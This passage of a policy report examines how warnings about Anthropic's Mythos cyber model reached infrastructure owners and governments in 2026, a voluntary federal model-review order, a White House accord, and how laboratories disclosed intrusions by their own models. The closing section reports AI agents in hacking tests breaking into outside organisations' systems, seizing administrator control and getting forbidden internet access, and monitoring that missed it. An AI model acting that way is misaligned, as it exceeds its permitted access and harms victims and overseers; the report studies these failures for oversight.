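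Health-ISAC published an equivalent bulletin for hospitals almost four weeks later, on 12 May. *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, warned that the model let non-experts carry out complex attacks and that similar tools would probably spread worldwide by late 2026.

Technology executives at large hospital systems already knew a good deal when they spoke to Becker's Hospital Review for *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida said that healthcare "appears absent from the partner list" and asked AI laboratories to include hospitals and their software suppliers. UNC Health in North Carolina was not on the published list either, but its executive Brent Lamm was working with suppliers that were using the new models to prepare updates, and he had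 begun warning clinical staff that systems might go down for maintenance at shorter notice. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health pointed out that hospitals depend on some older systems that will never get a patch. Hospitals can only isolate these systems from the rest of the network and plan for working without them.

None of these executives spoke for a rural hospital, and no public evidence shows that one received a private briefing or used Mythos Preview in the spring. The June executive order directed CISA to help rural hospitals obtain security tools, which suggests that officials thought the hospitals lacked them. The order does not show whether hospital managers had heard about the model. Managers at a small hospital could have read the Health-ISAC bulletin or received a call from a supplier without leaving a public record.

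Anthropic expanded its programme on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the first 50 or so, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group covered industries that were underrepresented in the first, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic would not name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The announcement does not specify whether the power companies included any electric cooperatives, the customer-owned utilities that serve much of rural America.

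The 150 probably included few small owners, because Anthropic looked for organisations whose software was so widely used that an attack on it could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A utility that supplies a town of 40,000 serves far fewer people than that, but it could still benefit if the maker of its pump controllers joined, found flaws and issued patches. This approach protects the most people per participant, but it does little for custom software that only one utility uses.

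Anthropic also had a security reason to be selective. In April unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's systems, and Anthropic had to revoke their access. Each new participant creates another way for this to happen, so all 150 had to meet security requirements first. A written warning carries much less risk and can go to any number of owners. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme included about 200 organisations, roughly one in a thousand of that number at best.

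### State and local governments and open-source maintainers

On 28 April, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), part of the governor's emergency services office, sent a written warning to California's state and local bodies. The warning, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), said they would have less time to find exposed systems and install critical patches. It first recommended basic steps: changing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and taking administrative pages off the public internet. It then gave agencies 30 to 90 days to shorten their patching times and divide up their networks so that an intruder could not move freely.

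The centre credited Anthropic's published documents, two security companies and Reuters, and it misdated the launch to 14 April. This suggests that it was working from public sources three weeks after the event. It might have left private information out of a public bulletin, but an agency with a direct line to Anthropic would probably have got the date right. One might expect Anthropic to contact the centre early, because it receives the AI safety incident reports that developers submit under California law. But California is a large state with its own cyber centre, so its experience is weak evidence of what a small county elsewhere received.

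Open-source software maintainers received the most specific information, because Anthropic reported flaws in their own code to them. Such a report gives the maintainer what they need to fix one flaw, but it need not cover what the model can do to other programs. A volunteer who receives a single report may not realise that hundreds more could follow.

By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. It was in talks with outside organisations about reviewing and repairing open-source code on a larger scale, and was working on reports that maintainers could sort through more easily. Maintainers may thus have been among the best informed and most overburdened recipients, and everyone else who uses their code has to wait for them to fix the flaws.

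### Owners and authorities outside the United States

The British government's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos itself. In an open letter on 15 April, eight days after the launch, the government described the model as "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any the institute had previously assessed, techpartner.news reported. The letter gave British companies a second opinion from testers outside Anthropic.

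British banks had more trouble getting the model itself. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said on 16 April that UK financial institutions would have it "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). GARP reported that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that UK banks had still not arranged access.

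They did have written guidance, however. On 15 May the Bank of England, the finance ministry and the main financial regulator published a joint statement telling firms to take "active steps" against the risk, American Banker reported. The authorities warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed, and set out what they expected on matters from governance to recovery after an attack. They created no new rules, but referred firms to a 1 May blog post in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a coming "patch wave" of software updates. In mid-May, American banks large and small had no comparable public guidance, though the largest had the model.

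The European Commission got a private briefing. Its economic commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, confirmed that Anthropic had described the technical details of the model's cyber abilities and risks to Commission officials, according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*. The Commission wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their own systems with the model, but in April, banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution that had it. Much like CISA, the Commission knew about the danger but could not offer exposed companies the tool that would reveal the flaws in their systems.

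Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that the Indian payment companies Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications were pressing Anthropic for access ten days after the launch. They had learned enough from the public announcement to want to check their systems. It is not clear from their requests what central banks and cyber agencies in Asia had heard.

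Foreign governments also had to worry about whether Washington would let them keep using American models. Diplomats were already expressing frustration over Project Glasswing in the spring, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes to export American AI*. A client briefing from Clearwater (2026), a healthcare security company, recorded that export controls led to the suspension of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

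Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026) quoted another justification, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

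Washington's request may not have been the only obstacle to sharing models with the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, so developers could again share models with the institute before release. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

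The argument for letting the US go first is reasonable. If a new model can break into American government networks, each additional tester increases the chance of a leak before anyone has repaired them. But many American and British organisations use the same operating systems and browsers, and the British government had based its open letter in April on the institute's tests. Delaying the tests would probably delay the next such letter, which American owners could also read. The request had been public for only 17 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal, and its practical effect may have been small.

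### Private briefings and open warnings compared

The table sets the private briefings and releases of the model beside warnings that anyone could read.

| Date in 2026 | Private briefing or access | Open warning |
|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | Anthropic briefs senior US officials | |
| 7 April | Bessent and Powell meet the bank chiefs | Anthropic announces the model |
| 15 April | | British government's open letter |
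| 16 April | | Notices from the water sector's centre and the Isle of Man |
| 28 April | | California's bulletin |
| 1 May | | UK cyber centre's post on the "patch wave" |
| Early May | Anthropic briefs federal technology chiefs | |
| 12 May | | Health sector's bulletin |
| 15 May | | UK financial authorities' statement |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join Glasswing | |
| About 9 June | CISA gets full access | |
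| 22 June | | Five Eyes statement |
| 24 November | | UK cyber centre's notice on attacks |
| 5 December | | FBI warning on attacks |

How long owners without private notice waited for a written warning depended on where they were and who served their sector. The Isle of Man, a small self-governing island in the Irish Sea, issued an official advisory within nine days. CSC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), from the island's cyber security centre, advised organisations to take exposed systems off the internet, install patches without delay and keep an inventory of their equipment. A government with far more staff could have published the same page of advice at least as quickly.

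CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public warning on 22 June. This was 85 days after the press first reported Anthropic's private warnings to officials. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that frontier models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the agencies did not specifically cite classified sources, so secrecy does not obviously explain the delay. The five governments may, however, have needed weeks to agree on the wording. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare 7-16-2026* (2026) noted that the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, had published its own guidance on frontier models by mid-July.

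The two warnings at the end of the year concerned attacks that had already begun. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Neither agency linked the attacks to Mythos Preview in these accounts, and the British centre described attackers who used cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Owners who followed the advice in the April notices would have had about six months to prepare before the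 campaigns the FBI described, whereas the FBI's warning came at least a month after those campaigns began.

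## The voluntary federal review system set up in June 2026

In the spring of 2026, there was no agreed procedure for passing on a warning about a dangerous model. Anthropic chose which officials to call, and the officials chose which companies to warn. On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order intended to make the process more regular for the next model. A developer may now voluntarily show a model to the government before releasing it, and the two may choose its first users together.

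### From a mandatory draft to a 30-day window

In the spring, White House officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order. An early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware, but by May the plan was voluntary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office on 21 May. Trump called it off hours beforehand, saying the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, had objected by phone, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

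*Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that the signed order asks for up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this "the AI industry's latest victory". Little else seems to have changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, and Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the May version already disclaimed any mandatory authority. The late objections therefore won developers a shorter window, but the order was already voluntary before Sacks called.

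A shorter window can also get the model to outside defenders sooner, because the window comes before the developer gives them access. Suppose the government had received Mythos Preview on 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using it widely, and had been the only outside party with access for the full window. The first Glasswing partners would have waited until 25 May under a 90-day window, or until 26 March under a 30-day window. Even 26 March may have been later than the date they actually got it.

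### How a model qualifies and who sees it first

In the text published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build the system. Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

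The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify by becoming much better at helping to design a pathogen. Ten days after the signing, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security, not wider AI safety concerns.

Next, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. This request is the closest thing in the order to a trigger, but it is a weak one because the process never starts if a developer finds a capability jump and does not ask.

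If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The order provides for confidentiality, protection of the developer's intellectual property and precautions against insiders who might leak or steal the model. The 30 days precede the model's release to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that receive it early, although many press accounts described a review before public release. Just Security, a legal forum, stresses this difference and points out that the order does not settle what happens to the government's access afterwards. On its reading, officials and a developer could decide never to release a model widely, leaving it with the government and a few partners indefinitely. Nobody has shown that this has happened under the order, but it is plausible, because Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from general release on its own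 initiative.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Officials had been involved in such choices before. According to Jones Walker, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April, and Anthropic did not announce the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations until 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. The order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner and no procedure for applying.

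Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that releases a model without showing it to anyone breaks no rule in the order. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the window, and suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

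These provisions do not create a notification duty. The 30-day limit restricts how long the government may hold a model before the partners get it, and sets no deadline for the developer to report what its testers have found. The order does not require officials who examine the model to warn infrastructure owners who are not trusted partners.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

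The Treasury had a shorter deadline, 2 July, to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Software maintainers were already struggling to keep up, and several teams scanning the same program could overwhelm them with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, rank them, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure owners take part voluntarily.

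The White House launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists the White House, CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department as participants, alongside open-source organisations and infrastructure owners that the administration did not identify. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates work on vulnerabilities and does not order companies to fix their flaws. At its launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, or how it would protect sensitive data. Data protection matters a good deal because a central collection of unpatched flaws would be valuable to any attacker who got into it.

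Gold Eagle is still unproven. Five weeks after the launch, Geller (2026) interviewed experts for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. They thought the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide which patches and temporary protections to apply first. That would be a modest but useful service to an organisation such as a waterworks with one technician. The administration could answer the sceptics by publishing how many flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed and how long owners waited for the patches.

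Even a well-run clearinghouse would handle reports of vulnerabilities rather than model capabilities. If a laboratory's testers saw a model learn to take over pump controllers, they could send Gold Eagle the flaws it used, but the order does not task Gold Eagle with warning water utilities about the model.

### A framework withheld from the public

On 4 August the administration presented the finished review framework at a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies. The companies agreed to the framework, which the administration said it did not plan to publish. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The administration did not tell the public the threshold, which models were included or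 who the trusted partners were.

The known details of the framework come from unnamed sources. They said it covers closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if the models are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Various administration officials carry out the review, with no single agency in charge. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's employees have limited use of it.

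Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible. This makes practical sense because tests on a half-trained model may reveal little about the finished one, but it makes the framework a poor means of early warning. In the earlier hypothetical, testers at Tarn Labs discover in March that a model can take over pump controllers, and managers decide in May to release it. Under the reported terms, Tarn would have no reason to approach the government until about May, so the officials who run the framework might not learn of the danger for two months.

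Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Nolan notes that this leaves out the releases that worry Washington most, from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though those companies might not have volunteered their models anyway. The exclusion has a more immediate effect on American companies that release open weights. They were unsure whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would switch to closed models that appeared to have government approval. Others thought the exclusion would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles. Smaller laboratories also objected that a few dominant companies were shaping the rules in conversations their competitors could not join.

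People with different political views criticised the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that favours enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies had seen could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who was co-sponsoring a bill to put frontier AI oversight in civilian hands, wanted that oversight in an agency that people could see and question.

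Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, wrote to the president on 9 September (ARI, 2026). They asked the government to release the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. They argued that members of Congress could not sensibly write a law on frontier models without seeing the rules already in use, and that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

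These are reasonable requests. The letter is less convincing where it treats the framework as a power to deny the public access to a model, since a developer can still refuse to take part. One of the signatories, the Center for American Progress, has argued at more length that Trump has created "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without authority from Congress, because his administration sets the standards, influences who gets early access and affects when companies release their models. Formally this is wrong, since the order expressly rules out a licensing power, but what the government did to Anthropic in June strengthens the argument.

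### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after disclaiming any power to license models, the government issued a directive on the use of Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. It was responding to a concern that had reached officials privately. Anthropic then turned the models off "for the entire world", including Americans, according to the online commentary *The Captured Exception*. It may have gone beyond foreign users because a company that sells access over the internet cannot easily tell a customer's nationality.

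In June, security experts wrote a letter appealing against these restrictions. In their view, the Mythos models were not unique. If other companies' models had similar capabilities, the directive might not work, because attackers could switch to those models while defenders who relied on Anthropic's lost a tool. The government lifted the controls 18 days after the models went offline, but it is unclear how much the letter influenced that decision.

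The episode shows that officials can act quickly on private information when they have a legal power to use. But a directive to one developer did not warn infrastructure owners, who needed to know about the concern if it was serious. It also deprived defenders of the models, with no benefit if the concern was not serious. *The Captured Exception* contrasts the June order, in which the state declined to govern AI by a general rule, with a directive that governed a single company "by hand", a commentator's phrase that fits the facts. A developer deciding whether to use the voluntary framework had to consider that the government could also restrict its models outright.

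Developers also faced less formal pressure, such as the White House's short-lived request in September about British testers. That request suggests American reviews were by then a real step before release, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The White House Accord of 29 September

Trump and the heads of six companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump published the two-page document on his social network, Truth Social, so anyone can read it, unlike the August framework.

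The companies promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also stop models from breaking into outside systems, as models from three of the signatories had done in or after tests.
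2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

None of these layers includes a duty to notify the government or infrastructure owners. The reports go no further than the board. If the internal controls revealed a capability jump, the company's directors should hear about it, but the Accord would not require them or the auditor to notify CISA. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. A company might mention a worrying result to its competitors at these meetings, but that would not alert a power company.

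The Accord improves on the June order by covering biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber abilities, and by calling for monitoring during training, when a jump may first appear. Reports to a board committee would also normally leave dated documents. After an attack, investigators with the legal power to obtain these documents could use them to establish what a developer had known and when.

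Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

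The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs this group, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
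|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring basic in-house standards for the safeguards into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

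Outsiders can easily check these commitments, for example by seeing whether a company has an auditor by the new year. The commitments mostly concern setting things up. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. None of the deadlines is for reporting to the government.

At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House included this assessment in its public statement, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, carried by The Jerusalem Post. The statement could give some comfort to a bank worried about its encryption, and it shows that officials can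 publish the conclusion of a technical assessment without the details.

### The case for confidential, voluntary channels

One serious argument for keeping these channels confidential and voluntary is speed. Anthropic warned officials in March without waiting for a rule, whereas the 2022 cyber incident reporting law still had no final rule four years later. A law that took as long would come too late for several generations of models.

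The events of 2026 support this for the first call but for little that followed. Federal technology chiefs waited weeks for a briefing, CISA waited longer for the model, and the Five Eyes agencies' public warning came later still. Even the first call is hard to judge because its date is not public. A legal deadline would not have slowed any of this, because it sets only the latest date for a report and developers can still call sooner.

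A better argument is that engineers may speak more frankly about a half-understood result if they do not expect to read it in a newspaper or hear it in court. Companies also stay silent partly because they fear officials will leak their trade secrets, and the June order offers protection against that. There was some goodwill to build on, too. In May, sources at leading laboratories told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to get defensive tools to defenders more quickly (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

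Axios also reported a second motive, avoiding "more draconian steps". Part of the companies' openness therefore depended on the prospect of compulsion, and might fade if that prospect did. The June directive could make developers more guarded, because it showed that a concern raised in private can lead to a model being unavailable for weeks. Mandatory reports can also be confidential, since lawmakers can restrict who may read them. Unrecorded conversations can mislead people later, as happened when Senator Warner and an anonymous official gave very different accounts of what Mythos had done to classified systems.

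Secrecy also keeps useful information from attackers. A detailed public report on a capability jump could reveal which kinds of software a model breaks most easily, before anyone has fixed them. A public benchmark might help criminals pick the most useful model and let a developer tune a model to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify the test questions and withhold details of unpatched flaws.

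They are weak reasons to withhold everything else. An attacker gains very little from learning who reviews a model, how a developer submits one or how a hospital can become a trusted partner, which are the sort of details the 28 organisations requested. The water sector's notice in April and the Isle of Man's advisory were useful warnings that told owners what to do without explaining how to attack anything. The attackers that the British cyber centre described in November had managed with cheap open models and illicitly resold access, so official silence about the best models had not kept them from getting useful tools.

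The last advantage is that the threshold can change. The NSA's director can raise or lower the classified threshold as models and defences improve, without a vote in Congress, and can base it on what a model does in tests. Some of Anthropic's most advanced models of 2026 did not reach California's fixed compute threshold. The federal design is clearly better for measuring dangerous cyber skills.

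But Congress could keep the threshold flexible without keeping it secret, by letting an agency adjust it and requiring the agency to publish a general description of each change. The test questions could stay classified. Under the present arrangement, outsiders cannot tell whether a change follows the evidence or suits a favoured company, and smaller developers cannot tell whether their next model will be covered. The reported exclusion of open-weight models illustrates the problem, because it would depend on how a developer releases a model rather than on what the model can do. A model that anybody can download could then escape review even if a closed model with the same ability to break into a hospital's network was covered.

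## How laboratories disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their models in 2026

In 2026, models built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside organisations' computers, mostly while the companies or their contractors were testing the models' hacking skills. Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations. The White House Accord later committed the companies to preventing such break-ins, but not to reporting them.

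If voluntary notice works anywhere, it should work for intrusions, since the developer has a victim it can call.

### The cases and their dates

The most extensive intrusion hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, with a timeline precise to the minute. In June, another OpenAI model, assigned to research medical spending, had got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

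Far fewer dates are public for OpenAI's two other cases. Its agents took over a German programming wiki in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts there to share answers, according to OffSeq's *OpenAI admits it didn't disclose rogue AI wiki hijacking incident*. *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a disclosure about US government sites on 25 September. Anthropic disclosed four cases and Meta disclosed one. The last row of the table covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

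| Case | Intrusion | Discovery by the tester or developer | Notice to owner | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | Unknown | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September (the owner is a government agency) | 24 September |
| OpenAI: US government websites | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September |
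| OpenAI: German wiki | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 6 September |
| OpenAI: website attacked in a contractor's test | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown; by 4 August | Unknown | 4 August |
| Anthropic: three cases | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July (one owner not reached) | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; by 20 October |
| Meta: unnamed organisation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
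| AISI: open-source project | 25–28 July | 28 July | Unknown; by 4 August | AISI is a government body | 4 August |

The next table gives the intervals in days from the start of each intrusion. The dates for Meta, the German wiki and the US government websites are too sparse to calculate intervals.

| Case | Intrusion to discovery | Discovery to owner's notice | Intrusion to owner's notice | Owner's notice to publication |
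|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 54 at most | 29 at least | 83 | 14 |
| OpenAI: contractor's test | Unknown | 6 at most | Unknown | 6 at most |
| Anthropic: earliest of three | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 | 3 |
| Anthropic: fourth case | 182–242 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AISI: open-source project | 3 at most | 7 at most | 10 at most | 7 at most |

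Anthropic gave only the month for its oldest cases, so its row shows ranges. The row is also based on the assumption that the organisation attacked in April was one of the two that Anthropic managed to reach on 27 July.

### How long the developers took to notice

Most of the delay in disclosure came before Anthropic knew about the intrusions. It began looking for them only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified three intrusions by the next day. Neither of the two victims the company reached had detected anything.

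That search was quick, but the AI agents it relied on missed a set of transcripts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a later assessment. Staff found the transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth intrusion dating from January. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for at least six months. The company acknowledged that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

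OpenAI had more warning before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July. An internal team saw agents getting forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of software inside the company. OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests the next day. OpenAI admitted in its report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

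The report to JFrog took one day and followed the usual routine for software flaws. OpenAI had no comparable routine for a model behaving alarmingly, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another. OpenAI is now writing a protocol that will specify, among other things, who decides whether to notify affected parties.

A reporting deadline that runs from when the developer learns of an intrusion would not have shortened most of these delays. It would have shortened the one in Australia, where OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the owner what it had found. Shortening the delay in Anthropic's January case would have required a rule that made Anthropic read its logs.

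### How the owners heard

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had found an OpenAI address.

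OpenAI therefore notified Hugging Face promptly once it had made the connection, but this was a week after the intrusion ended. The notice could still help Hugging Face work out what the agents had taken. Hugging Face already held evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI had less choice about admitting its part than the dates alone suggest.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, using an address where members of the public can report security problems. The company described a "security vulnerability", said a model had used it to read internal files, and offered a briefing. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

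The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, as reported in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He criticised OpenAI for the delay and for using a public inbox, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The inbox complaint is fair, because a company of OpenAI's size could have telephoned. But most of the nine days passed inside the Australian government, after its staff had read the message. OpenAI's wording may have contributed to the delay, since a cybersecurity team would normally treat a vulnerability as less urgent than a break-in.

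OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or digital keys). By October, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI was saying that the model had obtained both credentials and internal files. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no reason to change those credentials.

Anthropic tried to contact the three victims on the Monday after the Friday on which it identified the intrusions, but could not reach one of them. In another case, harmful code had run on 15 systems, one of which belonged to the victim Anthropic counted. In its July post, Anthropic said it had notified that company and the public registry that had hosted the code, but did not mention the operators of the other 14 systems. It reported in its later assessment that it had notified everyone affected.

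All three cases that Anthropic announced in July involved tests run with Irregular, a security firm that also tests models for OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website in a similar test, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Irregular could spot the same fault across several laboratories because it worked with all of them, which none of the laboratories could have done alone.

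Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's press statement did not name the victim or give any dates. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, asking when the company had detected the intrusion and when it had notified the victim. She gave him until 7 September to reply.

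### What governments heard

The US government learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from the victim. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until after somebody had notified the FBI, people familiar with the investigation told Reuters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

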